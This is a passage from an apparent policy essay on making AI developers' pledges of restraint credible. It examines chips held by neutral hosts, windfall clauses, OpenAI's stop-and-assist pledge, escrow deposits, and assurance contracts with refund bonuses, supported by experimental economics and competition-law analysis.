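Some AI companies already own large stakes in others. Microsoft, which also develops its own models, owns 27 percent of OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. This gives Microsoft some protection if OpenAI wins, but OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft.

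#### Chips on neutral ground

Chips may be the best asset for a state to pledge. Each side could keep half of its AI chips in a third country that lets them serve customers but not train new models. A side that cheats couldn't use those chips to race ahead, even before anyone detects the breach. If this halves both the racer's monthly gain and the victim's monthly loss in the earlier timing model, a four-month exposure gives T = 5.5 and S = 0, and the confidence threshold falls from 73 to 47 percent. After a breach, the host country could also let the victim use the racer's chips to catch up.

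The host would need to be hard to bribe, invade or cut off from electricity. The parties would also have to keep adding chips, because old ones lose much of their value within a few years. Neither side could count the chips held abroad toward its own reserve, since the host might be slow to release them after a breach.

#### A share of future profits

A developer can also pledge money it doesn't have yet. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away a substantial part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause defines such profits as a share of world output, one percent of which, for example, is now more than $1 trillion a year.

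A company pays almost nothing under the clause until it wins, so its current bank balance doesn't limit how much it can promise. The clause would also reduce T if racing led to enormous profits. But it was designed to benefit humanity in general, not to compensate a rival that held back, so it would do little to raise that rival's S. It also takes the same share from a careful winner as from a reckless one. A version meant to support restraint could charge a higher rate to a company that broke its pledge and send the extra money to the companies that kept theirs.

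A promise about distant profits can be undone before the profits arrive. OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn, but its 2025 restructuring removed the limit, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the company's obligations to the public, notes. A windfall clause would need to survive similar pressure from investors who wanted the profits for themselves.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

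In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged its own work instead of money. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise could protect a careful leader. A developer that slowed down to make its system safe when it was close to AGI would not have to worry about OpenAI overtaking it, and might gain OpenAI's staff and chips. The promise would not help a careful developer that had already fallen behind. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify.

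The promise was still in the original charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but its force is doubtful. New principles that OpenAI published in April left it out, according to Euronews (2026). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead, requires the new company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use.

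Not For Private Gain interprets the restructuring agreements as requiring OpenAI to adopt those principles. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still accepted the commitment, and to say how it had prepared to carry it out. The memorandum sets no test for when a rival qualifies and requires no payment if OpenAI refuses to help, so even a confirmed promise would be much like the unenforced guarantees in Andreoni's experiment. It may influence the people who made it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

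### When winning is worth more than the deposit

The most obvious weakness of a deposit is that the gain from racing may exceed what a company can pledge. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so the whole company was worth roughly $770 billion. If OpenAI's leaders believed that racing alone would bring $1 trillion more than joint restraint, they would still want to race after pledging the company's full value, even if they were certain to lose it. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter them.

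Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large commitment into small steps when players can't afford the full deposit. Each player gets its deposit back after one step and reuses it for the next. AI developers could commit to restraint for three months at a time, with a deposit large enough to cover the gain from cheating for three months. This works while cheating brings a gradual advantage, but once a developer could win outright within a single period, the deposit would have to match the whole prize.

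A state that won the race to superintelligence might also take its deposit back. If superintelligence gave it a decisive military advantage, no bank or neutral host could safely refuse its demands. The deposit holder therefore has to pay the victim while the race is still undecided, and slow inspections or appeals could delay payment until it is too late.

Even a very large sum may not deter a determined government. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its foreign reserves, and Russia continued the war. Ukraine also had to wait for help from the frozen money. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen assets. In December 2025 the European Union chose to borrow more money for Ukraine instead of using the reserves themselves. Russia had never agreed to forfeit the reserves, so this was not a true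 escrow. An agreement in advance would have removed some of the legal doubts and made it clearer what Russia would lose by invading.

Compensation may also come in a form the victim can't use. A company that falls behind could spend $20 billion on staff and computing power, but only if they were available. A state that has lost its security may not be able to buy it back. If the victim can't benefit from the money, the deposit works only as a penalty on a lone racer, so it has to be twice as large. This is another reason for states to prefer chips.

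For companies, the law may be the most immediate obstacle. Unlike a unilateral pause, an escrow requires an agreement between competitors, and a contract that limits their output and fines anyone who produces more resembles an illegal cartel agreement. Charness and colleagues warn that binding payments worked well enough in their experiment to raise concerns about collusion between firms. Swapping large blocks of shares could also break merger law.

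A government could solve this by exempting a narrowly defined safety agreement, or by requiring every leading developer to make a deposit before training large models. The second option would also cover developers that would never volunteer. But the requirement would apply only to companies under that government's authority, so getting a deposit from a foreign rival would still take a deal between states.

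## Contracts that bind only when enough others sign

Two rivals that both want restraint may each wait for the other to commit first. An assurance contract can end the wait, because it binds nobody until a set number of developers (the quorum) have signed. If too few sign by a deadline, everyone carries on as before.

People already rely on similar promises in ordinary business. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) cites federal deposit insurance and discount websites such as Groupon, which refunded buyers if too few others joined a deal.

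### How a quorum protects the signers

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes 100 units of effort. If everyone works, each resident gains 900, but one who stays at home while the others build it gains 950. Residents may therefore stay at home either to avoid wasting their effort or to get the dike for nothing. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have turned up, no effort is wasted, but residents can still gain more by staying at home while others build. If the mayor will start only when every resident has turned up, anyone who stays at home prevents the dike from being built, so nobody can gain by leaving the work to others.

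Suppose five AI developers are considering a contract that binds only if all of them sign. If they do, each gets 10 (R). If any refuses, they all keep racing and each gets 4 (P). As long as signers keep their word, nobody restrains alone (S) or races against restrained rivals (T), so those payoffs don't affect the decision. The contract therefore works equally well in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires much less trust. Without a contract, a developer had to be 73 percent sure that a single rival would restrain itself, whereas signing does no harm even if the others are almost certain to refuse.

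The contract's weakness is that refusing may do no harm either. A developer that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, because the contract will fail anyway. If everyone expects a refusal, nobody signs, and the contract fails as expected. For a dike contract among 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes, only one of which produces a dike.

Even a small cost of signing makes the problem worse. Suppose that lawyers' fees and nervous investors cost each signer 0.5 units. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all four others sign is above 8 percent (0.5/6). If the four decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each has to be at least 54 percent likely to do so.

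### The refund bonus

Tabarrok's remedy is a refund bonus, which a sponsor pays to each signer if the contract doesn't reach its quorum. Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract, because signing becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. With five developers and a bonus of 1, each developer's payoffs are:

| The other four developers | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
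|---|---|---|
| All sign | 10 | 4 |
| At least one refuses | 5 | 4 |

If the other four developers sign, the fifth puts the contract into effect by signing and gets 10 instead of 4. If any of the other four refuses, the race continues and everyone gets 4, but a signer also gets the bonus. Signing is better in both cases, so all five sign without having to guess what the others will do.

The sponsor then pays nothing. It owes at most 4 units, if exactly one developer refuses, but an outside guarantee for five developers had to offer the four victims of a single racer more than 29 units in total. The guarantee covers a much worse event because it pays developers that were exploited after they restrained, while the bonus pays developers that never stopped racing.

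In theory the bonus can be tiny, but in practice it must exceed the cost of signing. It should also stay below 6, the gain from joint restraint. Otherwise signers would earn more if the contract failed than if it took effect, and they might try to sabotage it.

A payment can change what people do even if nobody receives it. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run simply because depositors know they would get their money back.

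The proof assumes that every developer prefers joint restraint to joint racing. A developer that expects to win the race may prefer racing, and would then refuse to sign. If one of the five refuses, the other four still sign, so the sponsor loses 4 units and the race continues. If each developer is independently 90 percent likely to prefer joint restraint, the contract has a 59 percent chance of success and costs the sponsor about 1.5 units on average.

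Tabarrok found a similar problem in a model where the sponsor doesn't know how much each person values the project. When the values were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the sponsor's most profitable contract for a large group succeeded only half the time. In one example where the values clustered closely around the average, it succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

### When fewer than all must sign

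Requiring every signature gives each developer a veto. A reader of the forum post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* opposed using such a contract to fund asteroid deflection, on the grounds that somebody would refuse to sign for an obscure reason, such as worshipping the asteroid. Similarly, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later the United States and China are among those that have not.

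A lower quorum stops one refusal from blocking the contract, but it brings back the dangers that unanimity removed. Suppose four signatures out of five are enough, a single racer reduces every restrainer's payoff to −4, and the bonus is still 1.

| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7 (or 12 in the prisoner's dilemma) |
| 3 | −4 | 4 |
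| 2 or fewer | 5 | 4 |

No developer wants to sign fourth if the fifth will stay out, because doing so would bind four developers while the fifth raced. In the stag hunt, restraint by all five is still stable, since a developer that dropped out would get 7 instead of 10. But it is also stable for three to sign and collect their bonuses while two refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, this failure is the only stable outcome, leaving aside random strategies.

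Signing in public, one after another, would help in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the fourth developer could sign knowing that the fifth would then sign too, preferring a payoff of 10 to 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fifth would rather stay out and get 12.

Holdouts are a problem even if they are too weak to do much damage. Suppose four developers show restraint and get 8 each, while a fifth races and gets 11. Four developers are then willing to sign, but each would rather be the one that stays out, so they may all hold out in the hope that the others sign.

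Tabarrok shows that signing is again the dominant strategy, whatever the quorum, if only signers can benefit from the project. Developers who sign could withhold safety research from developers who don't. But they can't stop a non-signer from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe, and withholding research does little to protect them if the non-signer races.

A government could deal with both problems by binding the developers that refuse. Under a 1937 American law, for example, a marketing order approved by two-thirds of a crop's growers in a region can bind every firm that handles the crop there. A similar law could bind all five AI developers once four had signed. The fourth signature would then bring 10 instead of 4, and the fifth would make no difference. With the bonus, signing would never be worse than refusing. No single company could block the contract or exploit it, but the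 law would not bind a foreign rival.

### Cheating after the contract takes effect

A quorum doesn't stop a developer from signing and then racing in secret. An honest signer gets 10 if everyone keeps the contract and −4 if somebody cheats, while a developer that refuses to sign gets 4. If the other four are going to sign, signing is worthwhile only if the chance that at least one of them will cheat is below 43 percent, which means less than 13 percent each if they are equally and independently likely to cheat. The bonus doesn't help, because it pays out only if the contract fails to reach its quorum.

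The contract therefore also needs inspections and an escrow. Developers could pay their deposits when they sign, and the escrow holder would return the deposits and pay the bonus if too few signed.

### Experiments on fear and greed

Psychologists and economists have separately tested the two reasons for staying at home. They call the worry about wasting a contribution "fear" and the hope of benefiting from others' contributions "greed". With the payoffs used here, fear (P − S) is 8, and greed (T − R) is −3 in the stag hunt and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

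*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) compared two changes to a game in which a group benefits if enough members contribute. A money-back guarantee returned contributions if the effort failed, which removed the fear of contributing for nothing. A "fair share" rule made everyone contribute if the effort succeeded, which removed the temptation to benefit without contributing. In three replications, contributions were no higher with the guarantee than in the ordinary game, but were significantly higher under the fair share rule.

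Dawes and colleagues had expected this. If people think a guarantee will persuade others to contribute, they have more reason to keep their own money, which makes the guarantee less effective. The players' stated expectations partly supported this explanation but did not fully account for the result.

The finding is a warning about contracts that leave some developers free to race. It matters less if the contract requires every developer to sign, because none can then benefit from the others' restraint without signing. It also matters less in a stag hunt, where a developer does not want to race if it is confident that its rivals will hold back.

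Later work suggests that fear matters more than Dawes and colleagues thought. *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game* (Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) reports that Rapoport and Eshed-Levy showed in 1989 that fear can also cause groups to fail, although their groups too did best when everyone had to contribute. Cartwright and Stepanova varied the number of players and the value of success, and found that compulsory contributions did not always work well. Compulsion alone does not remove the fear, because a volunteer in such a game still loses money if too few others volunteer.

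Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker also tested money-back guarantees in 1989. Liu, Li and Swallow review later work in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (2020) and report that these guarantees tend to bring in more money than open-ended appeals. The effect can be modest. In a university's appeal to 3,000 households, promising a refund raised contributions by 20 percent, while raising the announced seed money from 10 to 67 percent of the goal increased them nearly sixfold. Early signatures from a few leading developers might likewise do more to attract other signatories than the assurance that the contract binds only if enough sign.

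### Experiments with refund bonuses

The first laboratory test of refund bonuses produced a disputed result. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, found that people responded to the bonuses as the theory predicted, but with systematic deviations. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), in which Tabarrok explains the contract to general readers, cites the experiment as evidence that bonuses increase the provision of public goods. Liu and colleagues read it as finding no significant improvement except under some special conditions. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Tabarrok invented the contract and Liu and colleagues were proposing a different design.

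In a larger experiment with clearer results, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put 280 students into groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. If the project went ahead, each member received between 20 and 100 dollars, whether or not they had contributed. The group's total benefit averaged 600 dollars and never fell below 469, so every project was worth funding. If a campaign failed, contributors got their money back and, in some campaigns, a bonus of 20 percent of their pledges.

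| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses significantly increased the success rate. The difference between them was not significant, but the early bonus cost the sponsor less. Campaigns with the early bonus had raised 234 dollars on average by halfway, compared with about 165 in the others. When the bonus covered all pledges, many people waited until the final seconds, and some campaigns narrowly failed as a result. The sponsor of an AI contract could likewise offer the bonus only to developers that sign well before the deadline.

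A third of the campaigns with an early bonus still failed, although every project was worthwhile. This doesn't contradict Tabarrok's proof, because the groups didn't need a contribution from every member and people could choose how much to give, so each could still hope that the others would pay. The experiment resembles a contract with a low quorum more than one that requires every signature.

Liu and colleagues tested fixed payments with projects of up to six units, each funded separately. Every version with a payment did better than the version without one. Their theory implies that the size of the payment matters more in this setting, because the group always fails if the payment is too small and can either succeed or fail if it is very large. They also tried the method with real donors, who were asked to fund a farmer's delay in cutting a ten-acre hayfield so that birds could nest there.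 The results were encouraging, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

The closest experiment to a contract that takes effect without everyone's agreement is about property sales. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* describes a 2026 study by Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas in which a project needed several owners to sell, but an owner who held out could earn more. The buyer's offers took effect only if enough owners accepted, and in one version those who accepted received a bonus if too few did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. This is good evidence that a bonus can reduce holding out. But an AI developer that signs takes a greater risk, because another developer's refusal to sign could leave it worse off than if the contract had failed.

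### Why such contracts are rare

Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, which Tabarrok wrote in August 2026, states flatly that refund bonuses work in the laboratory. Outside it, hardly anyone uses them. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), the post that prompted the remark about asteroid worship, lists only four earlier attempts:

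- a charity campaign that raised $300 from 20 people
- a book review that found nine of the ten backers it needed
- a request for $700 to pay for a house dinner, which failed
- an appeal for $2,500 in play money to add a dark mode to a website, which failed, although the developer added the feature anyway

The author then raised $629 in the same way to build a platform for such contracts. These sums are too small to be much evidence about the method.

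The post gives several reasons why the contracts are rare. Most people who could use them have never heard of them. A sponsor has to guess how much people will pay, find those people, and risk its own money. The offer can also look like a scam, and one reader of the dinner appeal asked whether it was illegal. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another forum post, argues that the contracts probably can't raise large sums, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a project above some minimum.

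Most of these obstacles would be smaller for AI. A sponsor could identify the leading developers, talk to each privately and explain the terms. The sponsor would still have to find out whether each developer preferred joint restraint, and a company hoping for better terms might hide that it did.

### An assurance contract for AI developers

#### Who could pay the bonus

Suppose signing costs each company $100 million, mostly because investors worry that the company may slow down. A bonus of $150 million would more than cover that loss. With five companies, the sponsor would risk at most $600 million, which a government or a very rich foundation could afford. The OpenAI Foundation could too, but other companies might distrust a contract sponsored by a rival's owner.

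A bonus of this size would matter only to a company that already wanted joint restraint and doubted that the others would sign. A company that valued winning the race at hundreds of billions of dollars would still refuse. To persuade it, the sponsor would have to pay it for restraint itself, which would raise R and cost far more.

Offering a bonus can also convey information. In a laboratory experiment on crowdfunding, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, found that entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones. Investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without. A government that had sounded out every developer could likewise show its confidence that they would sign by offering a bonus it would have to pay if too few did.

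If the signers were the United States and China, the sponsor would risk only one bonus, since at most one of them could sign a contract that failed. But the main risk of signing would be political, and money would not do much for a president who had offered to slow down and looked weak when the other side refused. A neutral holder who collected the signatures in secret and published either both or neither would help more.

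Secrecy would also help companies, but it would remove the encouragement of seeing others sign. A holder could publish the number of signatures without the names, although with five signers, rivals might guess who was missing.

#### What the signers would promise

Signatures are much easier to verify than pauses, so an assurance contract avoids the ambiguity that Irving objected to in conditional pauses, at least until the contract takes effect.

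The contract's wording matters because a promise to "pause frontier development" would invite the kind of dispute that followed Anthropic's six-week delay. A cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean propose, would be easier to audit. For example, five companies could agree to keep that share below 15 percent for six months, with fortnightly reports and a fixed end date.

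The contract should also name the developers that have to sign. If any five signatures were enough, five small companies could bring it into force while the leading developers continued unrestrained. It would also need to release the signers if a developer that had not signed caught up with them. If Chinese developers did not sign, the American companies could still sign a contract that expired before their lead was gone.

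#### Competition law

An assurance contract between competitors has the same legal problem as an escrow, because it limits what they produce. Having each company deal only with the sponsor may not solve it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired when each accepted the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it. The Court did not require proof that they had spoken to each other. A sponsor that sent five developers a contract conditional on all their signatures would be making a very similar proposal.

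The contract could also require government approval before it takes effect. Merging companies already sign contracts that depend on approval from competition authorities, and AI developers could do the same while they seek an exemption from competition law. They could also promise to lobby together for a legal limit on all developers once enough of them had signed. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors.

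#### Pledges by companies and staff

No leading developer appears to have signed a pledge to restrain AI development that takes effect once a formal quorum has signed. Amodei supports a verifiable global freeze if others join, but he has set no deadline and offered no text that another company or country could sign. Safety frameworks with competitor clauses instead bind a company at once and release it if a rival is less careful.

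As far as is publicly known, employees have not made such a pledge either. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed a public statement but did not contract to stop work. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses to work on a more capable model, but not a third of its researchers. A staff pledge with a quorum would be simple to design. Researchers could promise to stop such work once a third of them had signed, and a neutral third party could keep the names secret until then.

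The nearest precedent is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they had much less to lose by leaving. The episode shows that AI staff can act together quickly when someone protects them from the consequences. But a pledge to stop capabilities work would put the value of their shares at risk, and a rival would be more likely to offer them jobs continuing that work than to help them stop.
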